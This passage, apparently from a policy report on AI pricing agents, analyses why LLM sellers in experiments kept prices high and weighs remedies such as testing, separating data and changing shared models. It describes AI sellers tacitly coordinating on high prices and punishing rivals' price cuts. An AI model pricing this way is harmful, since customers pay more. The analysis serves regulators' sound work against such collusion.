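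| The sellers misread the market | Undercutting would be profitable, or the price index changes with the currency unit | Test the sellers before use and correct their errors |
| The sellers share confidential data | One firm's data change the prices that another receives | Separate, delay or aggregate the data |
| The sellers share a model | Prices fall when one seller switches to a different model | Have the provider change the model, or have sellers use different ones |

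Delaying sellers' responses to price cuts would weaken only some forms of punishment. In the two-firm logit market, a single period at the Nash price deters a cut from the monopoly price if it follows immediately. If the cut goes unanswered for two periods, the seller that made it gains about 0.15 before losing 0.11, so the cut is profitable. But if the punishment is to charge the Nash price forever, the rival could wait 18 periods to respond and still deter the cut at a discount factor of 0.95. Slower responses would also hurt customers, because rivals would take longer to match genuine price reductions.

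Hiding sellers' prices from each other lowered prices in several LLM experiments, but it would be even less practical in most shops. Customers need to see prices to compare them, and a rival can usually look at the same page.

Misreading the market calls for a different approach. A firm whose seller misses a profitable price cut is losing money, so it already has a reason to fix the problem, and a fine for collusion would punish it for something it had not noticed. Testing the seller in simulated markets, at several currency scales and with different rivals, could reveal the error before customers pay higher prices. Instructing the seller not to collude is unreliable. But correcting errors may not lower prices permanently, because a more capable seller might also be better at recognising when to match its rivals' cuts.

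The RealPage remedy would do little about either of these causes. It restricts the use of confidential data, but the LLM sellers in the experiments reached high prices using their own results and their rivals' public prices. Requiring confidential rental data to be old or aggregated would not stop a seller from responding to a price that a rival has just posted.

The Autorité de la concurrence sees a greater risk of tacit coordination if merchants use only a few different agents. It reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84 percent of the market for AI agents, but that figure does not measure use in pricing. Requiring competitors to use different models could increase the risk, since some mixtures of models in Lee's experiments produced higher profits than markets with a single model.

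A model shared by many sellers might be easier to correct, because its provider could change it for all of them at once if tests showed that it tended to keep prices high. An authority might have to rely on the provider's cooperation, because selling the same model to two competitors does not by itself create an agreement between them.
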